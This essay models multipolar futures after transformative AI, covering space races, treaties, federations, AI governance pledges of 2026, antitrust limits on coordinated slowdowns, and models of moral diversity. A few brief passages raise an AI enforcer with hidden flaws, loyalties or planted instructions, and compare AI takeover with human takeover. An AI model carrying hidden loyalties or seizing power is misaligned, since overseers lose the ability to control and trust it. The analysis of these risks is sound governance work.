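The 37.5% figure applies to a world where two power holders waste over a third of all resources but still trade perfectly with each other. This combination may be rare, because holders who can make binding promises about how to use a galaxy can usually also promise not to race for it. The gun charity deal both stops a wasteful contest and funds something both sides value, so counting its benefits as a gain from trade and again as a reduction in waste would count the same $2,000 twice.

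Suppose there is a 50% chance that the holders in the first example can make reliable deals. If they can, they waste nothing and each gets 0.8. If they can't, they waste 40% of everything in a race and each gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The average is 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 each would expect from a peaceful ruler chosen by coin toss. But trade doesn't make up for waste in either case, because the holders waste nothing when they can trade. If the chance of reliable deals fell below 40%, the coin toss would be better.

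Private information can cause both failures too, since bluffing can prevent a trade as well as start a war.

Still, trade and reduced waste don't always go together. Two linear holders with no shared use to trade over would both gain from a treaty against racing. Trade can also leave a conflict in place, as when people swapped votes to defeat a third party and the larger contest continued. Rivals might also waste many galaxies before they trust each other enough to trade with whatever is left.

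How much trade can win back may depend most on how many parties have to agree. Two holders can swap galaxies without anyone else's consent, while a treaty against racing for unclaimed territory may need nearly everybody to sign. If 98 of 100 power holders trade freely but two refuse to stop racing, those two can waste much of the unclaimed territory. The other 98 can still trade what they already own, if they can defend it.

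## Institutions that allow diverse values and limit rivalry

If two power holders out of a hundred refuse to stop racing, the other 98 need some way to make them stop. Anybody strong enough to do that could also decide what everyone else may value. This risk can be limited by separating control of force from decisions about how to use resources, as some governments already do. Swiss cantons, for example, run their own schools and set their own income taxes, but have no armies with which to attack each other.

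Contest theory also suggests that parties can limit rivalry without sharing the same values. Under anarchy (at r = 1), a hundred equal parties spend 99% of their resources on fighting, regardless of what each wants the output for. If each instead gave 2% to a body that protected everyone's share, they would keep the other 98% and could still hold a hundred different sets of values.

The separation can't be complete, because some values concern what other people do. Someone who wants no animal anywhere to suffer won't be satisfied with a protected share, and locusts would object to any limit on racing. Letting members do as they like at home can also protect terrible cruelty, as when the US constitution left slavery to the states until 1865. Enforcing a rule against such cruelty requires the ability to look inside every member's territory, which takes far more power than guarding borders.

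### Four designs

| Design | Who controls force | Loss it mainly prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton with a pluralist constitution | One body | War, arming and races | Nobody can resist it if it goes bad |
| Federation with common defence | A shared force, while members keep their own laws | War and arming among members | Members may rearm or leave |
| Division of space before anyone leaves | Each owner, in its own region | Races for unclaimed resources | Owners may cheat once they are far away |
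| Agreements carried out by jointly built AI | An AI with a limited task | Preventive war and broken deals | The AI may have hidden flaws or loyalties |

A pluralist singleton would have a monopoly on force but guarantee each group a share of resources to use according to its own values. It could also impose an inheritance rule to limit population pressure. Such a body might start as an AI project. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that whoever controls superintelligence could gradually become something like a world government, so the project's internal rules might permanently shape the distribution of power. The paper therefore favours a project run by several countries, or by one country that distributes power widely at home. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) describes a call for mid-sized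 economies to build advanced AI together, though the aim of the call was to avoid dependence on the leaders in AI.

Members of a federation save the most resources by no longer arming against each other. Suppose that holding a territory takes a fifth of the resources needed to seize it, and that five equal members face one outside rival of the same size. Without a federation, each member would have to devote all its resources to defence, because the other five powers might attack it together. If the members trust each other, each needs to devote only 20%. If they can also share a force that reaches whichever member is attacked, each needs to contribute only 4%. Members at different stars would still need 20% each, because help would arrive years too late.

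Dividing space in advance removes the reason to race for it, since arriving first no longer brings ownership. The parties could draw lots for regions, then trade them. If shares depended on existing holdings, using holdings from a past date would prevent a rush to acquire more before the division. Fishing quotas based on past catches can cause this kind of rush, as boats catch more fish to qualify for a larger quota.

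The strongest party seems to have less reason to agree to such institutions. In Sandberg's open race, a group with 51% of the resources can win everything. Forethought argues that a guaranteed 80% of very large resources is much better than an 80% chance of all of them. That is true for satiable values, but a party that values resources linearly would be indifferent, unless the race wasted resources or risked a war. The best time to agree is therefore before anyone knows who will lead.

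A jointly built AI could enforce promises that parties would otherwise break once they became stronger. The rivals would design and inspect the system together, then give it control over something they all need, such as launch sites or a large reserve of computing power, which it would withhold from anyone who broke the treaty. In the earlier example of preventive war, the declining state could get 56% of the original resources by fighting and the rising state 24%, so both would prefer any permanent split that gave the declining state between 56% and 76%. An AI that could hold them to such a split would remove the reason to attack. Nobody has built such an AI, and the rivals would have to be sure that none of them had put hidden instructions in it and agree on who may correct it if it misreads the treaty.

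### Treaties over territory that nobody governs

In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the lands outside Europe along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. They had seen little of these lands, and the people who already lived there had no say. The Treaty of Tordesillas helped the two countries avoid war over the Americas, but it didn't bind France and England, which ignored it. The treaty also set no line on the far side of the globe, so the two crowns quarrelled over the Spice Islands until Spain sold its claim in 1529. In Brazil, Portuguese settlers moved far beyond the line, and Spain eventually accepted most of what they had taken.

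The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 took the opposite approach and left ownership unresolved. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops had fired over the heads of a British party trying to land. Under the treaty, countries don't have to give up their claims, but nothing they do while it is in force can strengthen them. Building a new base therefore doesn't help a country gain territory, which removes the main reason to race. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets voting members inspect each other's stations at any time. Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but did not fight in the treaty area.

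Cooperation under the Antarctic Treaty has been easier because nobody has found a profitable way to mine Antarctica. Members negotiated rules for mining in the 1980s, then dropped them and banned mining in 1991. Any voting member can ask for a review of the ban from 2048. Decisions require consensus, and China and Russia have repeatedly used this requirement to block new marine reserves. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree not to compete for something before it becomes valuable, but weak evidence that they would keep the agreement afterwards.

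Space law has a larger gap, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not settle who owns extracted resources. The treaty forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other celestial body, and bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit. According to the Belfer Center's *The New Space Race*, the United States, Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates now recognise rights to extracted resources in their own laws, and NASA has bought small amounts of lunar soil to build a legal record. The major powers never supported the 1979 Moon Agreement, which called lunar resources the common heritage of mankind. More than 60 countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, while China and Russia are gathering partners for a separate lunar station. A UN working group is still discussing whether to have shared rules on resources.

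People emptied oil fields and killed off the bison herds under the rule that they owned only what they extracted. Under the same rule, a company that took an asteroid apart could own all of it without claiming it first. Forethought points out that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that grabbed resources within the solar system could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone. Any member can also leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice.

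### Federations and shared pastures

Swiss cantons fought several wars with each other, mostly over religion, but have fought none since 1847. The war that year lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people. The winners then wrote a federal constitution that gave the defeated Catholic cantons equal seats in one chamber of parliament and let each canton run its own schools.

Other federations failed to prevent war between their members. The American Civil War killed more than 600,000 people, and Yugoslavia broke up in a series of wars that began in 1991. The German Confederation of 1815 had a common defence, but Austria and Prussia each kept a large army, and in 1866 they fought each other. France and Germany have not fought since they began to pool their coal and steel industries in 1952, but American troops and nuclear weapons could also explain that peace. States that already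 trust each other are more likely to federate, so it is hard to tell how much the institution itself helps to prevent war. The failures suggest that a shared force is not enough if members can still raise armies to match it.

Some groups have limited rivalry with much less central power. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each family send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. An official who caught somebody breaking it kept half of the fine. Ostrom found eight features that the lasting systems tended to have:

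- clear limits on the resource and on who may use it
- rules that fit local conditions
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people who live under them
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside governments that let users make their own rules
- for large systems, smaller groups nested within bigger ones

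She also examined failures, including Turkish fisheries and a Sri Lankan irrigation project, and found that they lacked most of these features. Because she looked for patterns in a small set of cases, her list shows what lasting systems have in common but cannot prove that adopting those features would save a failing one.

Several of Ostrom's features could suit power holders who share a solar system. They could mark boundaries, send inspectors and settle disputes within days. Small first penalties fit poorly, because a farmer who takes too much water can pay a fine and take less next week, but nobody can call back a probe already travelling near the speed of light. Ostrom's villagers also expected their grandchildren to be neighbours, while space settlers can leave for good.

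### Where AI agreements stand in 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 has gone furthest in getting governments and companies to sign the same text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and remained open to new endorsements. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies.

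Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have ways of shutting down models they control. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a lot to their own judgement. Governments that signed promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and both groups promised to share warnings about serious incidents. The text has no penalties or deadlines. It also doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so even perfect compliance would not end a race. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the signers have no common risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

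The Manchester Compact is a British aim for the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, and nobody has agreed to any of it yet. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four parts: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks, and use for good purposes. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation, so Britain will not set an example by passing its own law first.

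On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A day later he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He also repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A Secretary-General can't impose such measures. The *red lines* campaign had urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, but by early December they had not done so. In the United States, executives signed an agreement with President Trump in September, but it consists mainly of self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief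 calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

None of these proposals would bind the United States and China to slow down together. Forethought is more hopeful about a joint slowdown than current politics suggests. It argues that leaders of both countries would dislike an economy that doubles every six months, and that spies would soon discover cheating, so each side could hold back as long as the other did. This would fail if a few months of secret progress could give one side a permanent lead, because the other side would discover the cheating too late.

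### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Companies that agree to end a race may be sued for it, an obstacle that governments don't face. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a lawsuit that paying users of AI chatbots filed against the four companies in California on 18 September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of the other companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that gives subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

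The dispute is partly about what counts as waste. In Tullock's contest, rivals who agree to spend less save resources, and nobody else loses. But when AI companies race, their customers get better products sooner, so an agreement to slow down could help the companies and hurt their customers. Such an agreement could also reduce the risk of a disaster that would harm everybody. American courts are reluctant to weigh that kind of benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

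Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies could start without one. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) describes a proposed bill to protect legitimate joint security work, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports another attempt at an exemption in Congress. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity, and its *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view that the companies want to keep competitors out.

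Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law allows more coordination than the debate implies (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to private agreements to slow down, a much smaller one to shared safety research, and no obstacle if a government orders everyone to slow down.

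### When the enforcer becomes the danger

A force strong enough to stop any two members who break the rules could also crush two who obey them. This happened in the alliance of Greek cities that Athens led against Persia from 478 BC. Many members paid money instead of sending ships, and Athens spent the money on its own fleet, which it then used to rule them. When the island of Naxos tried to leave, the Athenians forced it to stay, and in 454 BC they moved the alliance's treasury to Athens.

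Defenders of a central enforcer reply that it could have very narrow powers, such as stopping attacks and unauthorised launches. But legal limits tend to loosen over time. The US constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and in 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that this power covered a farmer who grew wheat to feed his own animals. Physical limits may hold better. An enforcer with interceptors around launch sites, but no means of occupying territory, would find it harder to impose a religion.

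Members can also divide control of the enforcer among several directors. Suppose there are ten, and each independently has a 10% chance of being captured by someone who wants to misuse the enforcer. A captured director votes for abuses and against proper enforcement.

| Votes needed to act | Chance that captured directors can misuse it | Chance that they can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 director rules alone | 10% | 10% |
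| 6 of 10 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 10 of 10 | One in 10 billion | 65% |

Requiring a simple majority of directors protects well against misuse and still lets the enforcer act. Requiring unanimity also protects against misuse but makes the enforcer useless, a problem familiar from Antarctic governance. This result depends on the directors making independent decisions. If all ten relied on copies of the same AI adviser, one hidden flaw could compromise them all, and the risk of misuse would return to about 10%.

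Even an honest enforcer could permanently protect whatever values its founders happened to hold. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed a limit of 19 years. Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global satellite network, began with temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

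Expiry dates create a problem that Forethought's proposal doesn't address. If a ban on attacking lapses in 20 years, a party that is losing power may prefer to fight now because it fears the terms it will get then. It seems better to make the rules against attack permanent and let the rules about what people may do with their resources expire. Similarly, Germany's parliament can amend most of the constitution, but can't abolish the division into states or the protection of human dignity.

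### Settlers out of reach

In 1763 Britain forbade its American colonists to settle west of the Appalachian Mountains. Thousands went anyway, and Britain had too few soldiers there to stop them. Settlers at another star would be far harder to police, so any rule for them would have to work without forces on site to enforce it.

Parties to a treaty could build its rules into every spacecraft they launch. Before launch, each party would check that the others' probes are instructed to stay within their owner's region. Each expedition could also include AI observers from several parties. Like stable values, such rules would be easiest to maintain in simple probes. A colony of minds that redesign themselves may come to see the treaty as outdated, since the people who made it died long ago.

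The other option is for everybody to wait, which would give up very little reachable space even if the wait lasted a thousand years. Forethought proposes restrictions on large-scale use of space that might start only when some condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% the size of Earth's. It also suggests a clause in new space laws that would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system.

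Enforcing a delay on launches gets harder as economies grow. A one-tonne probe at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as humanity now uses in eight days, so nobody could launch one secretly today. Somebody who collected all of the Sun's light would gather that much energy in less than a ten-millionth of a second and could easily hide the launch among other uses. A delay would therefore need limits on energy use within the solar system as well as on departures, and the parties would have to agree on them while a launch still takes too much energy to hide.

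## Models that weigh waste against diversity

Agreements to prevent waste may fail, so it matters how much waste a world with many power holders could suffer and still be better than a world with one. That depends on how much plurality adds to the value of the future, which under some assumptions is nothing.

### A small share or a small chance

Suppose a hundred power holders have linear values, and none of them values what the others would do with the galaxies. If they divide the galaxies equally, each gets 1% of what it wants. If they draw lots and let the winner rule, each has a 1% chance of getting everything it wants. Both options are worth 1% on average. But if dividing the galaxies leads to a race that wastes 5% of them, each share is worth 0.95%, and the lottery is better for everybody.

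The comparison is the same for an outside observer. If one person in 10,000 has the right values, a random ruler has a one in 10,000 chance of having them, while an equal division gives people with those values one 10,000th of all resources. John (2025) argues that giving everyone a say guards against a wrong moral theory taking control and destroying all value. If value is linear in resources, however, this protection replaces a small chance of a perfect future with the certainty of a very poor one, and the average value stays the same.

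The tie depends on linear values. The table shows what each of the hundred holders could expect under other values if 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

| What the holder values | 1% chance of everything | Certain 1% share | Waste that would make them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources without limit (linear) | 1% | 1% | None |
| Satiable, with one galaxy giving half of the maximum | 1% | Almost 100% | All but about a hundredth of one galaxy each |
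| Value that grows with the square of resources | 1% | 0.01% | The lottery is better even without waste |

The last row comes from *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, an essay by Tomasik (2013), which gives the example of someone who thinks a happy brain twice as large is four times as valuable. Such a person would rather gamble than share, but Tomasik thinks people like this are rare.

He also describes how a compromise can give both sides more than the lottery would. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. With equal chances of taking over the future, each side can expect 50 points out of 100. Suppose instead that the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Each side might then get 60 points. If waste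 reduces both scores in proportion, the compromise remains better than the lottery as long as less than a sixth of all resources is wasted.

On a linear view, any waste makes a world with many power holders worse than the lottery unless having many holders also brings some benefit. That benefit could come from trade, from satiable neighbours who leave most resources to others, from better thinking about values, or from a lower risk of disaster.

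### Forethought's four types

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) models how these gains change with the number of power holders. It assumes that the correct moral view is linear, and divides power holders into four types:

- *Bodhisattvas*, named after figures in Buddhism who help others reach enlightenment, act on the correct view. They want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing societies.
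- *Rivals* also have linear values, but want something incompatible, such as untouched space or endless copies of themselves.
- *Easygoers* have satiable values. They might want a pleasant Milky Way and care little about anything farther away.
- *Destroyers* would ruin almost everything if they could. Some might be locusts, and others might recklessly threaten to cause vacuum decay to extort concessions.

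Leave destroyers aside for now. After AI has transformed the economy, an auction sells off space. Easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, so bodhisattvas and rivals can buy the distant galaxies cheaply. If all holders start with equal resources, the future achieves this share of its possible value:

**B / (R + B)**

B is the number of bodhisattvas and R is the number of rivals. If there are no bodhisattvas, the value is close to zero, because on a linear view even a happy Milky Way is a tiny part of what is possible.

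Suppose each holder has a chance p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. With N holders, the average result is

**p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]**

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one holder is a bodhisattva or a rival. If each type makes up one person in 10,000, the results are:

| Power holders | Average share of possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
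| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

At first, each new holder raises the chance that at least one holder is a bodhisattva. Once both types are almost certain to be present, adding more holders makes the result more predictable but no better on average.

Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are. Forethought guesses that 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1–100% of that smaller group have the right starting intuitions. Multiplying these gives a range from one person in a million to one in four. If every order of magnitude in that range is about equally likely, each tenfold increase in the number of holders adds a similar amount of value, until gains level off at about a million holders. If rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas, the gains stop earlier.

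Having more power holders could also improve how they think about their values. Forethought expects that having 10 to 100 equals who disagree would protect a ruler from flattery, provided they talk to each other. As the number rises to about 10,000, so does the chance that at least one holder will defend a rare but important moral idea, or use AI to search millions of value systems for such ideas. For these reasons, and because of the case for moral public goods, Forethought puts the best number of power holders between 10,000 and a million.

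Moving from one ruler to 10,000 would therefore help far more than moving from a million to everyone. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is especially important compared with preventing more diffuse concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality.

### When one destroyer is enough

Adding destroyers changes the model because a single one can reduce the value of everything to zero. This hardly matters when there are few holders, since the future probably has no bodhisattva to lose. Once there are many, there is probably already a bodhisattva, so each new holder mostly adds risk.

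Forethought's "wild guess" is that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, with each order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, the chance of at least one destroyer is about 9% among 10,000 power holders, 56% among a million and 98% among 100 million, and the best number of power holders falls to about 10,000.

If destroyers, bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one in 10,000, the best number of holders is about 5,500, and the average value is 19% of the maximum. That is 1,900 times as good as a random ruler. But with more than about 85,000 holders, a destroyer is so likely that a random ruler would be better. If destroyers make up one in a million, that threshold rises to about 8.5 million holders.

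Forethought doubts that a single person could do so much damage, because others would probably see the danger and prevent it. The model also sets the number of potential destroyers equal to the number of power holders, but a world could have a million owners of galaxies and still allow only a few closely watched groups to build the most dangerous technology.

### How much waste would reverse the ranking

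In the model without destroyers, a random lone ruler achieves 0.01% of the possible value and a large trading population achieves 50%, or 5,000 times as much. The population would have to waste more than 99.98% of its resources before the lone ruler became the better choice. Ord put the chance that a race would waste most of the galaxy at about 30%. Even if a race destroyed everything in 30% of cases, the population would average 35% of the possible value, or 3,500 times as much as the ruler.

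The same ratio applies to S, the chance of avoiding a conflict that leaves almost nothing. In this model, a world with many power holders and a 99.9% risk of destroying itself is better than a perfectly safe world under a randomly chosen ruler. Few people would choose the riskier world, and someone with satiable values would certainly reject it if the ruler kept everyone safe and comfortable.

The result also depends on the model's assumptions, changed here one at a time:

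| Assumption | Lone ruler | Many holders | Waste that would reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01% | 50% | More than 99.98% |
| No trade | 0.01% | 0.01% | Any |
| Rivals make up 10% of people | 0.01% | 0.1% | More than 90% |
| One person in 10,000 is a destroyer, and there are 5,500 holders | 0.01% | 19% | More than 99.9% |
| The ruler has a 10% chance of being a bodhisattva | 10% | 50% | More than 80% |

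The large population's advantage comes entirely from easygoers trading away galaxies they don't want. Without trade, every holder keeps an equal share of every region, and bodhisattvas own only 0.01% of the distant galaxies, the same as the average under a randomly chosen ruler.

Trade can work very badly and still preserve most of this advantage. If only 1% of the easygoers' distant galaxies reach bodhisattvas and rivals, the average value is about 0.5%, and waste would have to exceed 98% to cancel the benefit. If only 0.1% do, waste would have to exceed 83%. Easygoers could also leave distant galaxies unclaimed, in which case bodhisattvas and rivals would have to race for them instead of buying them.

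The more common rivals are, the less a plural future is worth and the less waste it takes to make it worse than rule by one randomly chosen person. A random ruler achieves p on average, and a large population achieves p/(p + q). The population can therefore waste a share of 1 − (p + q), which is the share of easygoers among all holders, before losing its advantage. If about a tenth of people have linear preferences, as Forethought's rough guess implies, the population could waste up to 90%. If nine-tenths of people came to want resources without limit, it could waste only 10%. In that case they might still gain by jointly funding things they all value a little, which Forethought calls moral public goods.

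### A ruler who is not random

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* expects people who seize power to have more "dark triad" traits (narcissism, ruthless manipulation and a lack of empathy) than most people, and some might be sadistic or vengeful. It tentatively concludes that an AI takeover would be less bad. But it also suggests that people often behave badly to gain something, so a ruler with secure power and enormous wealth might treat others better.

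Some people expect much more from rulers who have time to reflect. They discuss this in terms of *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which is roughly what someone would want after learning and thinking as much as they wished. The essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* takes the hopeful side, while granting that Putin has done terrible things. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* takes the other side, though a commenter there guesses that only about 1% of people would have more sadism than empathy once they were free of pressure.

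The case for plurality is stronger if a single ruler would be worse than average. If there were no waste, a single ruler would rank above plurality only if the chance of getting a bodhisattva exceeded 50%. Forethought found that a surprising number of its early readers thought even a dictator would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal future. Forethought is less hopeful, because moral facts, if they exist, may seem so strange that a ruler who learned them wouldn't want to act on them, and without such facts, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

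If reflection does lead most people to the correct view, it would help whether power is held by many people or by one. Suppose 60% of people would become bodhisattvas, 20% rivals and 20% easygoers. A random ruler then achieves 60% on average and a large population achieves 75%, so the ruler does better on average only if the population wastes more than 20% of its resources. Waste is therefore a stronger argument for a single ruler under optimistic assumptions about human values, because a random ruler is then more likely to be a bodhisattva.

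A generous ruler could have a similar effect. An easygoer with 20 billion galaxies has no use for most of them and might let others have the rest. If there were a 10% chance of this, and bodhisattvas and rivals then divided the distant galaxies equally, a lone ruler would achieve about 5% on average. The plural world could waste up to 90% and still be better. But the ruler might refuse for fear that the new owners would become powerful enough to rebel.

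### Adding the cost of a race

Forethought mentions a wasteful space race only as something a destroyer might start. Otherwise, its model allocates the galaxies by auction, and nobody uses up resources to win them. This is the model's most important omission on the question of waste, because waste may increase with the number of power holders.

One way to include this cost is to replace the auction with Tullock's raffle. Easygoers stay out, and the bodhisattvas and rivals compete for the distant galaxies. If there are n of them, they use up all but 1/n of the prize. With one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people, and no destroyers, the averages become:

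| Power holders | Average value with an auction | Average value with a race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.25% |
| 100 million | 50% | 0.0025% |

The best number of holders is now about 7,500, and a random ruler is better than having more than about 25 million holders. Even if no destroyer exists, the optimum therefore falls to roughly the lower end of Forethought's range of 10,000 to a million.

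These figures are close to a worst case for a race over unclaimed galaxies, because they assume that rivals can use up resources worth almost as much as the galaxies themselves. In a single contest, rational rivals can waste at most half of all resources, which would leave a large population with at least 25% of the possible value. Only a long series of contests could raise the loss to near the figures in the table.

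The result is much worse if holders can also seize what others already own. Under full anarchy with r = 1, N equal parties keep only 1/N of their resources, and fighting consumes the rest. Even if they could somehow still trade, 10,000 holders would achieve only 0.0043% (43% divided by 10,000), less than half as much as a random ruler, and no larger number would do better. Having more power holders can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether their property is secure.

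### Values below zero and people who think alike

Apart from destroyers, the model has no power holders who make the future worse than nothing. Suppose that some want to fill galaxies with suffering, and that each galaxy they control is as bad as a bodhisattva's is good. They too would give up little to get distant galaxies. If they were twice as common as bodhisattvas, with rivals still at one in 10,000, the future's value would average −0.01% under a random ruler and −25% under a large trading population. Trade increases the influence of anyone with linear values, good or bad. In this case waste would make the future less terrible, and a rule against cruelty would matter much more than a treaty against racing.

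Dividing resources also makes gradual improvement possible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if different groups settle different regions, the future could have any value from almost zero to nearly the maximum, depending on how much space goes to those who use it best. People could then improve the future slightly by winning a slightly larger share for better values, whereas under a single ruler they would have to change the ruler's mind.

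Forethought warns that its numbers are sensitive to guesses. It suspects that the true optimum is higher than its models suggest, partly because the correct moral view may be satiable and partly because many ways of concentrating power favour bad people.

The model also assumes that power holders differ as much as randomly chosen people do. People who seize power together are more likely to know each other and think alike, especially in small groups such as the staff of one AI company. If 10,000 power holders belonged to 100 groups, and everyone within a group had the same values, the original model would give an average of only 1%, rather than 43%. But all 10,000 could still compete with each other, so they could waste as much as 10,000 dissimilar power holders while being only as diverse as 100.
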